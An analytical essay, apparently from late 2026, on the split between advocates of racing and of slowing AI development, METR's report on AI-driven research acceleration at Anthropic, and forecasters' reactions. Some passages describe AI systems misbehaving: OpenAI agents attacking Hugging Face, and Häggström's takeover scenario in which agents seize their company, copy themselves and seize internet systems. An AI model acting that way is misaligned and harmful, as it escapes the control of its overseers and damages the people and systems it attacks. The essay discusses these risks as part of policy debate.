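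### From short timelines to a national race

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked for the FTX Future Fund and then on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that became the best-known argument from short timelines to a national race. It went roughly like this:

1. From GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, AI progressed from about the level of a preschool child to that of a clever high-school student.
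2. More computing power and better algorithms each multiply the effective computation in the largest training runs by about three a year. In the four years after GPT-4, Aschenbrenner expected a total gain of between 1,000 and 1 million times, with a best guess of 100,000. That would produce another jump of the same size, which made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".
3. Companies could then run hundreds of millions of AI researchers, which might do ten years of work on algorithms in a year or less and produce superintelligence.
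4. Whoever had superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage.
5. AI companies guarded their secrets so badly that China could easily steal them.
6. The American government should therefore lock down the laboratories and take charge of the project, as it did with the atomic bomb. A healthy lead would also leave time to slow down for safety at the end.

The first three steps are forecasts about technology. Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the same time, expected much the same. Both men also thought a theft by China was likely. Yet in one ending of *AI 2027*, the race with China leads to human extinction.

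The sixth step is much weaker than the others. A government crash programme would give China a strong reason to start its own, which could shrink the lead that is supposed to allow time for safety work. The plan also depends on researchers learning to control superintelligence in that time, which Aschenbrenner thought they could do with a lot of help from AI. Someone who expects it to take them ten years could reject his policy even if they accept all his dates.

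Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund that bets on the AI boom, and it had more than $1.5 billion by mid-2025. The fund suggests that he believes his forecast, though it also gives him a financial interest in a rapid build-up.

### A vetoed law and a company to automate all work

People had to take sides on a particular rule when California considered SB 1047. The bill, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over a disaster such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage.

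Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, while LeCun, Ng, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

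In April 2025 the forecasters Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI, a research group that depended heavily on Open Philanthropy's money, to found the company Mechanize. They wanted to automate all work, and began by building simulated workplaces where AI agents practise tasks and receive grades. Many effective altruists were angry that people their movement had paid to study AI progress were now speeding it up.

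The three founders expected transformative AI later than most people in either camp. Barnett, who defended Cotra's old timeline against Yudkowsky in 2025, had a median of 2045. The founders also expected gradual progress, eventual explosive economic growth, and fairly little trouble getting AI to do what people want. One critic suspected they had talked themselves into long timelines so they could work on an exciting project. That is possible, but Barnett had published his reasons for years before he had a company to promote, and one could make the same accusation against anyone whose career depends on AI being dangerous.

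Mechanize has also argued that full automation is inevitable, so people can only choose whether to bring it about sooner. Altman's message to Musk in 2015 started from the same premise, and so did Vinge's warning in 1993 that no ban could work. The premise is plausible, since different people often make the same invention at about the same time. But an inevitable invention can still be delayed by ten years, and most of the cautionary camp would be very glad of that.

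### A ban without a date, and the election money

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on the development of superintelligence. Unlike the six-month pause the institute had asked for in 2023, the ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed the statement, as did people far outside the field, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Signatories did not have to agree on when superintelligence would arrive.

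By then the two camps were also raising money for the 2026 American elections through two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they stay independent of the candidates (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*; Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
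| Notable backers | Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife | Amodei ($1 million); Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit, on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections |
| Spending on Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Brockman had separately given $26 million to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Trump, according to Fortune (2026).

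Bores had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so neither network could claim much of a victory. In the general election, Leading the Future spent most of its money on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". AI committees spent a total of $79 million on 68 seats, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

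The results are weak evidence about whether Americans want a race. Most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, and on the same day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, but people can object to a data centre near their home without having any opinion on superintelligence.

### The slowdown calls of 2026

Calls to slow down came mostly from outside the companies until the summer of 2026. That July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that automated AI research might make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing the whole field, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's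 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI, and that OpenAI had helped with the statement's wording.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would rather have everyone slow down than have everyone race. But a company can win by racing if its rivals slow down, and it loses by slowing down if they race, so they all race. An enforceable rule for every company would solve the problem, which is why people who were building AI as fast as they could were able to sign the statement without contradicting themselves.

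Amodei went further in September, in the essay that mentions his father. He wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI was speeding up AI research across the industry and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar goals could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree to limit the speed of progress, and that governments then seek a deal with countries such as China. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed that a slower pace was needed.

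Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. He compares studying the dangers of the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He is probably right that those models would have taught researchers little, since the models of 2026 show far more of the behaviour that worries people. But governments could have used the time to develop tools for checking whether a rival was secretly training a model. In July 2026 Amodei signed a statement complaining that the world still lacked such tools.

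The White House wanted companies to regulate themselves. In late September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026: *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

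The US and China made a little progress on cooperation by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). China had already called US AI companies' talk of pacing a "Cold War tactic", in the words of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

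On November 30 Amodei proposed a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the use of AI to improve AI, and give the government power to slow the most advanced work. He also revealed that Anthropic had delayed a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, pointed out that the timing mattered because Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress.

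The proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Other critics thought them too weak. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were promoting a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal safeguards were in place.

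Eli Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long Amodei's measures would delay two of the project's milestones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives these median delays.

| Measure | Delay to the superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 60–90 days before using each new model to improve AI (Amodei's proposal for a law) | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
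| Wait 14 days (Anthropic's voluntary experiment, if it continued throughout) | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimated that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The estimate depends on a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland thought it was slightly too low. Even if the true figure were five times as high, the delay would be about two weeks.

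### How soon and how fast

The division between the camps is partly independent of AI timelines. People hold every combination of the two views:

| | Build as fast as possible | Slow down, stop or set conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI probably within about ten years** | Aschenbrenner (2024): AGI is plausible by 2027, so America must win | Kokotajlo (2026): a median of 2030 for top-expert-dominating AI, so the industry should pause or slow down a lot |
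| **AGI probably later, or no useful date** | Barnett (2025): a median of 2045 for transformative AI; co-founded Mechanize to automate all work | Gebru (2026): no date; developers should build narrow systems instead of AGI |

The table doesn't show how common each combination is. Timelines probably affect how urgently people press for a policy, since few would demand an emergency halt to something they expected in 2080.

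Amodei is harder to place because his position has changed. After an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Anthropic stressed "the need for democracies to keep the lead" and said extremely capable AI might arrive by 2026 or 2027. Nineteen months later, Amodei still expected it very soon but wanted to slow down. He said he had changed his mind because of faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face.

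### Why they split

Critics of the companies usually give money as the explanation. It fits the election spending well, since Leading the Future's largest donors have a lot to gain from light regulation. It also helps explain why nearly all of OpenAI's staff supported Altman in 2023, although many also liked him or feared that the company would collapse.

But people with similar financial interests have chosen different sides. Brockman paid for a campaign against strict AI laws, while OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer both signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let him keep them.)

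By July 28, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the petition, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If owning shares in an AI company were enough to stop people from supporting a slowdown, Anthropic's rate should have been low too. The percentages are rough because the employee numbers came from LinkedIn, and the differences may partly reflect whom the organisers asked, since they seem to have concentrated on senior people.

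Incentives explain the kind of slowdown companies support. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. A company may lose its customers if it stops alone, but a rule that slows everyone equally leaves the leader in front. Lifland estimates that the measures Anthropic has taken on its own would delay it by weeks at most.

Another possible cause is what people believe about China. Aschenbrenner's whole policy depends on those beliefs, and Amodei rejects a pause mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing. He and Amodei would both keep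 building if China were determined to race, but they disagree about whether to pause first to find out if it is.

Rivalry with China can't explain how the split began, though, because Altman was worried about Google in 2015. The circle around Mechanize's founders wants fast progress but criticizes hostility towards China.

Beliefs about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, explain more of the division. Amodei and Lifland largely agree about dates and evaluators, and much of their remaining disagreement is about alignment. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that with the right choices people can make it "very small". Lifland thinks this will take many years of slowdown. A country acting alone can slow down by no more than its lead over its rivals, and Lifland says America's lead over China is nowhere near that long.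 America can therefore go some way towards safety without a treaty if Amodei is right about alignment, but it needs one if Lifland is right.

Aschenbrenner and Barnett also fit this pattern, since both want AI developed quickly and are fairly optimistic about alignment. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study likewise found that different expectations of near-term progress explained little of the disagreement.

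This evidence is limited because it consists mostly of what people say about themselves. Someone who wants to build AI has a motive to believe that it can be made safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A survey could test for motivated belief by asking the same researchers about alignment before they joined an AI company, while they worked there and after they left.

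Friendships and careers clearly affected who took part. Thiel met DeepMind's founders through Yudkowsky, Anthropic's founders had worked together at OpenAI, and Mechanize's at Epoch AI. People who work together may also adopt each other's opinions, which could be one reason so many more of Anthropic's staff signed the petition. But it is much harder to predict from these ties which side a person will take. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo were colleagues at OpenAI and reached opposite conclusions about a national race.

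## The November 2026 report on Anthropic and the reactions to it

When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, one of his main reasons was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. People outside the companies had little way to check this until November 5, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over the next three weeks, several well-known forecasters moved their predicted dates for superhuman AI much earlier, and others argued that this was a mistake.

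### What METR found

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, staff numbers, AI use and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

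METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade. METR's staff disagreed about some of the details.

The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to combine the results of many benchmarks. METR also tried other ways of analysing the data:

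| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The extra speed at 1.4 is less than half of what it is at 1.9.

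The scores of unreleased models also affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could have seen one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably helped in late 2025. It saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers told METR there were "signs of life".

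Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and the analysis of several bottlenecks. Readers can therefore see some of the evidence for the doubling, but they have to take the 80% largely on trust. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

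In August, Anthropic had made the more modest public claim that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in a private version of the report was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

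The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. The policy applies when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market launch that it "may imminently meet" this condition. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

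### From a doubled pace to a date

The result surprised the AI Futures Project, which calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. (If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate of 1.9, it added about 0.7.) In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, which gave the earliest dates, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. Progress was about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

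Kokotajlo had previously given the superhuman AI researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. In November Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development much. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
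|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use the full model, but keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

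The last method starts with many simulated futures and discards those that don't fit METR's estimate. The forecast becomes later if the remaining runs must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because the speed-up in the typical run had been growing faster than that.

This is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model is broadly right. But the model had given this evidence a very low probability, so the few runs that fit it may match this one number and get the rest wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in their model and reached no strong conclusion. The simpler methods agree fairly well, but several depend on figures from Anthropic or its staff, so they aren't all independent confirmations.

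Ajeya Cotra had taken no part in her METR colleagues' assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold. She also tried to work out how much AI must be speeding up individual researchers:

1. AI gets better through more training compute and better algorithms. If the two had contributed equally and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would need to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allowed for a range of two to three times.
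2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, and the compute for experiments stays on trend, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra guessed that the speed-up now had to be about ten.

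A tenfold speed-up in this sense means each researcher gets ten days to think and work for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less, because they would get in each other's way. Anthropic's staff had reported a roughly twelvefold speed-up in informal polls, which Cotra thought matched her estimate surprisingly well. She wrote that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration keeps compounding.

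The match with the polls is weak support. METR (2026) had complained in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff revealed little about risk, because of its small sample and wording, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR also treated the newer polls as very loose evidence.

### Davidson's feedback loop

A forecaster can expect AI to automate AI research soon without expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. Tom Davidson, who had modelled timelines at Open Philanthropy and now writes for the research group Forethought, separated the two questions. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages:

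1. More capable AI provides more research labour.
2. More labour increases the total research effort, which also depends on compute for experiments.
3. More research effort produces more capable AI, and the loop begins again.

An intelligence explosion requires this loop to be strong enough that progress keeps accelerating with a fixed supply of computing power. A weakness at any stage could prevent the explosion. In Cotra's calculation, for example, ten times the labour produces only about three times the research effort if the computing power for experiments doesn't increase.

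Davidson thought METR's findings made the link from capability to labour look much stronger than he had believed, because about two years' worth of ordinary progress seemed to have produced far more extra labour than he would have expected.

He changed his mind less about whether a shortage of compute would hold research back. Anthropic had sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless. But a shortage of compute for experiments could still limit progress to several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, so researchers with a fixed supply of chips might never find them.

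He also thought research effort was producing slightly more progress than he had assumed. People who doubt that AI caused the acceleration need another explanation for it, so they should raise this estimate more than he did, unless Anthropic also greatly increased its hiring or its compute for experiments.

Davidson moved strongly towards shorter timelines and moderately towards an intelligence explosion, but still thought it "could go either way". He was less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seemed to be. Even without one, he expected automated research to speed up progress a lot. Forethought had argued that companies could soon run far more automated researchers than there are human researchers.

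### Christiano's call for a pause

Paul Christiano, who had argued for gradual progress in 2018, gave one of the most alarming forecasts. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. In the interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slowed down.

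*Timelines are getting crazy short*, by the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), describes how this might happen. In his scenario, a group of AI agents takes control of the company it operates in and copies itself onto computers elsewhere. Billions of copies then seize the systems that run the internet before moving against the American government. Häggström was already shortening his timelines before he heard the interview, and wrote that it gave him further reason to do so.

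Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and American companies would feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. He also thought that no single existing method had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that companies would mostly be hoping AI would solve the problem during the explosion. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives his estimate of the chance of disaster as 50% if development continues at full speed.

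Nikola Jurkovic, who had worked on the timeline model for *AI 2027*, reached a similar view about timing. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) put the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 and called for a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic thought that most non-technical people in AI safety were doing work that would produce results too late, and that they should lobby AI companies or the Californian government instead.

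Christiano's policy doesn't require confidence in his dates, since someone who put the chance at 5% rather than one in three might still want companies to protect their models first. Jurkovic's career advice depends much more on when AI arrives, because a person who gives up ten-year projects for a one-year campaign loses a lot if it takes ten years.

Not everyone who was very worried accepted the new dates. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought some people were overreacting to the report, and that many should have changed their forecasts months earlier, when the companies were already describing the acceleration. He advised against any plan that would fail if the crucial events came after 2027.

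### Other explanations for the speed-up

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but later became less comfortable with the explainer. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the report concerns only the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines already accept that AI may automate this work. They expect the delay to come afterwards, while AI collects data from other fields, and METR's results can't show whether they are right.

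This is a good objection to treating the report as evidence for superintelligence in 2027. But it doesn't affect the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher that year, so Tadepalli also needed to dispute the cause of the acceleration.

He noticed that METR had ruled out training compute as the cause but not compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to give them more chips to test their ideas. Using a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, he calculated that doubling experimental compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. It would also reduce the labour needed in Cotra's calculation from nine times to four and a half times.

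Tadepalli doesn't have figures for Anthropic's experimental compute, so this is a guess. Some of the effect would still be due to AI if Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster. But the cause matters for forecasts because Anthropic can't keep doubling its supply of chips as easily as it can run a better model.

Tadepalli also found the reported labour speed-ups hard to believe. He worked out that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. The figure follows if doubling everyone's speed is worth as much as quadrupling the staff. A sevenfold speed-up is then worth as much as having 49 times the staff, so about 2% of the researchers with the models would match all of them without.

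OpenAI had asked its researchers to make a similar choice. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep using frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. On Tadepalli's assumptions, these answers imply that AI made the researchers only about 1.3 times as fast and sped up overall progress by 10% to 12%.

Asking respondents to choose between AI and colleagues is probably better than asking "how many times faster are you?", because they have to think about what they would lose. But OpenAI's question compared new AI with older AI, so it left out the help that GPT-5.2 already gave, and OpenAI's researchers may have gained less than Anthropic's. Tadepalli himself expected the true effect to be somewhat larger. His two explanations also explain only part of METR's main result. Multiplying 1.24 by 1.12 gives about 1.4, which matches the estimate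 based on all developers' models but is well below 1.9.

Tadepalli's last piece of evidence was Google DeepMind. He had thought it was out of the race, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have better internal models to help with research. Google's new Gemini models then caught up on public benchmarks, which should have been difficult if internal AI were already the main source of progress. Tadepalli accepted that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models, so its catching up is stronger evidence against a permanent lead than against acceleration.

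### What AI does inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's time horizon for 80% success with data from companies that had measured AI on their own staff's work. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 110 times too high for both companies.

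Naam estimated that if the extrapolation was right, the best model should have had a horizon of 26.7 hours by September 1. The internal central estimates were only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so his figure was 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. He blamed the difference on messy real work, which benchmarks tend to leave out because it is hard to grade automatically.

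A gap of this kind needn't delay transformative AI for long. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling the real-world horizon would reach any given length about 20 months later than the extrapolated one. Naam's more important finding was that OpenAI's horizon had grown much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, though four months is a short period for judging a trend.

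Naam's critics replied that the capability index might be the wrong basis for extrapolation, that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the internal tasks might have been impossible. Naam couldn't determine whether Anthropic was far ahead because it hadn't published comparable data. He called its redactions irresponsible for a company that expected AI to double its pace of progress, and asked AI companies to compete on transparency.

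Naam's data is stronger evidence against the original *AI 2027* than against the November revision, because none of the revision's simpler methods extends the time horizon. But the data is hard to reconcile with the large speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported. Either Anthropic's AI is much more useful than its rivals', or researchers can gain a lot from AI that often fails at longer tasks, or the reported speed-ups are too high.

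### Scepticism about speed

The philosopher Dan Williams took a more sympathetic view of the forecasters in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He divided their outlook into three expectations: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after. He accepted the direction of each but doubted that the changes would be as fast or as large as the forecasters expected.

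Like the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, Williams wanted very strong evidence before expecting something unprecedented. He thought the evidence was substantial, and mentioned METR's assessment and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician had found with Claude that week. But he still expected slower self-improvement, weaker and more uneven superintelligence, and more gradual social change than the forecasters did.

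Williams didn't think any argument for this was conclusive, so he thought sceptics had to accept that the forecasters might be right and that governments should take the possibility seriously. His position is easier to defend than a claim that AI progress is about to stop, but governments would still not know how long they have to design rules.

Before METR's assessment came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had offered a social explanation for the alarm. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) argued that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies any concern about AI, and that employees who were already anxious a year earlier are more anxious now that they work beside thousands of busy AI agents. He recalled similar warnings in 2023 and 2024 about dangers that didn't arrive when predicted. His explanation may help account for the mood inside the companies, but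 it can't explain a change in benchmark scores.

CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, held a workshop in July 2025, before anyone had data from inside Anthropic. Its report, *When AI Builds AI*, found experts divided over whether automated research would lead to rapid acceleration. Some saw AI's use in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

### Kokotajlo against Erdil

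On November 27 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who now works at Google DeepMind. Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. He had planned a debate, but he writes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) that Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed more than he expected.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether better AI could keep speeding up AI research with a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that this would produce an explosion within three years, because he didn't think the evidence justified more. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. He thought full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate greatly. He also thought weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data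 would soon disappear. Tadepalli didn't think METR's report could support that claim.

Fairly modest evidence could close much of the gap between the two men's probabilities. Someone who starts at 20% should move to 50% after seeing evidence that is four times as likely to appear if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. Both men accepted that the gap wasn't huge, and that even Erdil's figure was high enough for society to need a serious plan. They also agreed that America should stop antagonising China if it might need a global treaty on superintelligence.

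They still disagreed about what to do. Erdil thought it was too early to pause. Kokotajlo said that unless AI companies slowed down substantially, people would probably lose control to AI with the wrong goals within a couple of years, though he didn't expect everyone to be dead by then. They also disagreed about whether the fairly good behaviour of today's AI was a reason to expect kindness from systems that were far smarter and more numerous than people.

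Their dates differed much more than their probabilities. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil predicted that AI in 2027 would be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed.

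## How each group's forecasts have fared

Nobody can score Kokotajlo's and Erdil's predictions for 2027 yet, but many older forecasts had reached their target dates by late 2026. Those older forecasts allow a comparison between superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and the people around effective altruism who took AI seriously early. Most of them concern what AI systems can do or how much money they earn, because these questions can be answered within a few years.

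### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had known answers. Four of them tested how fast AI would improve. Three were about scores on benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened:

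| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI should therefore favour the experts by almost four to one. The other three results also favour the experts, but they add less evidence than independent results would, because faster-than-expected progress in language models explains all four.

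The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 0.6 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. They may have done better on AI partly because they were optimistic about technology in general, and AI happened to advance quickly.

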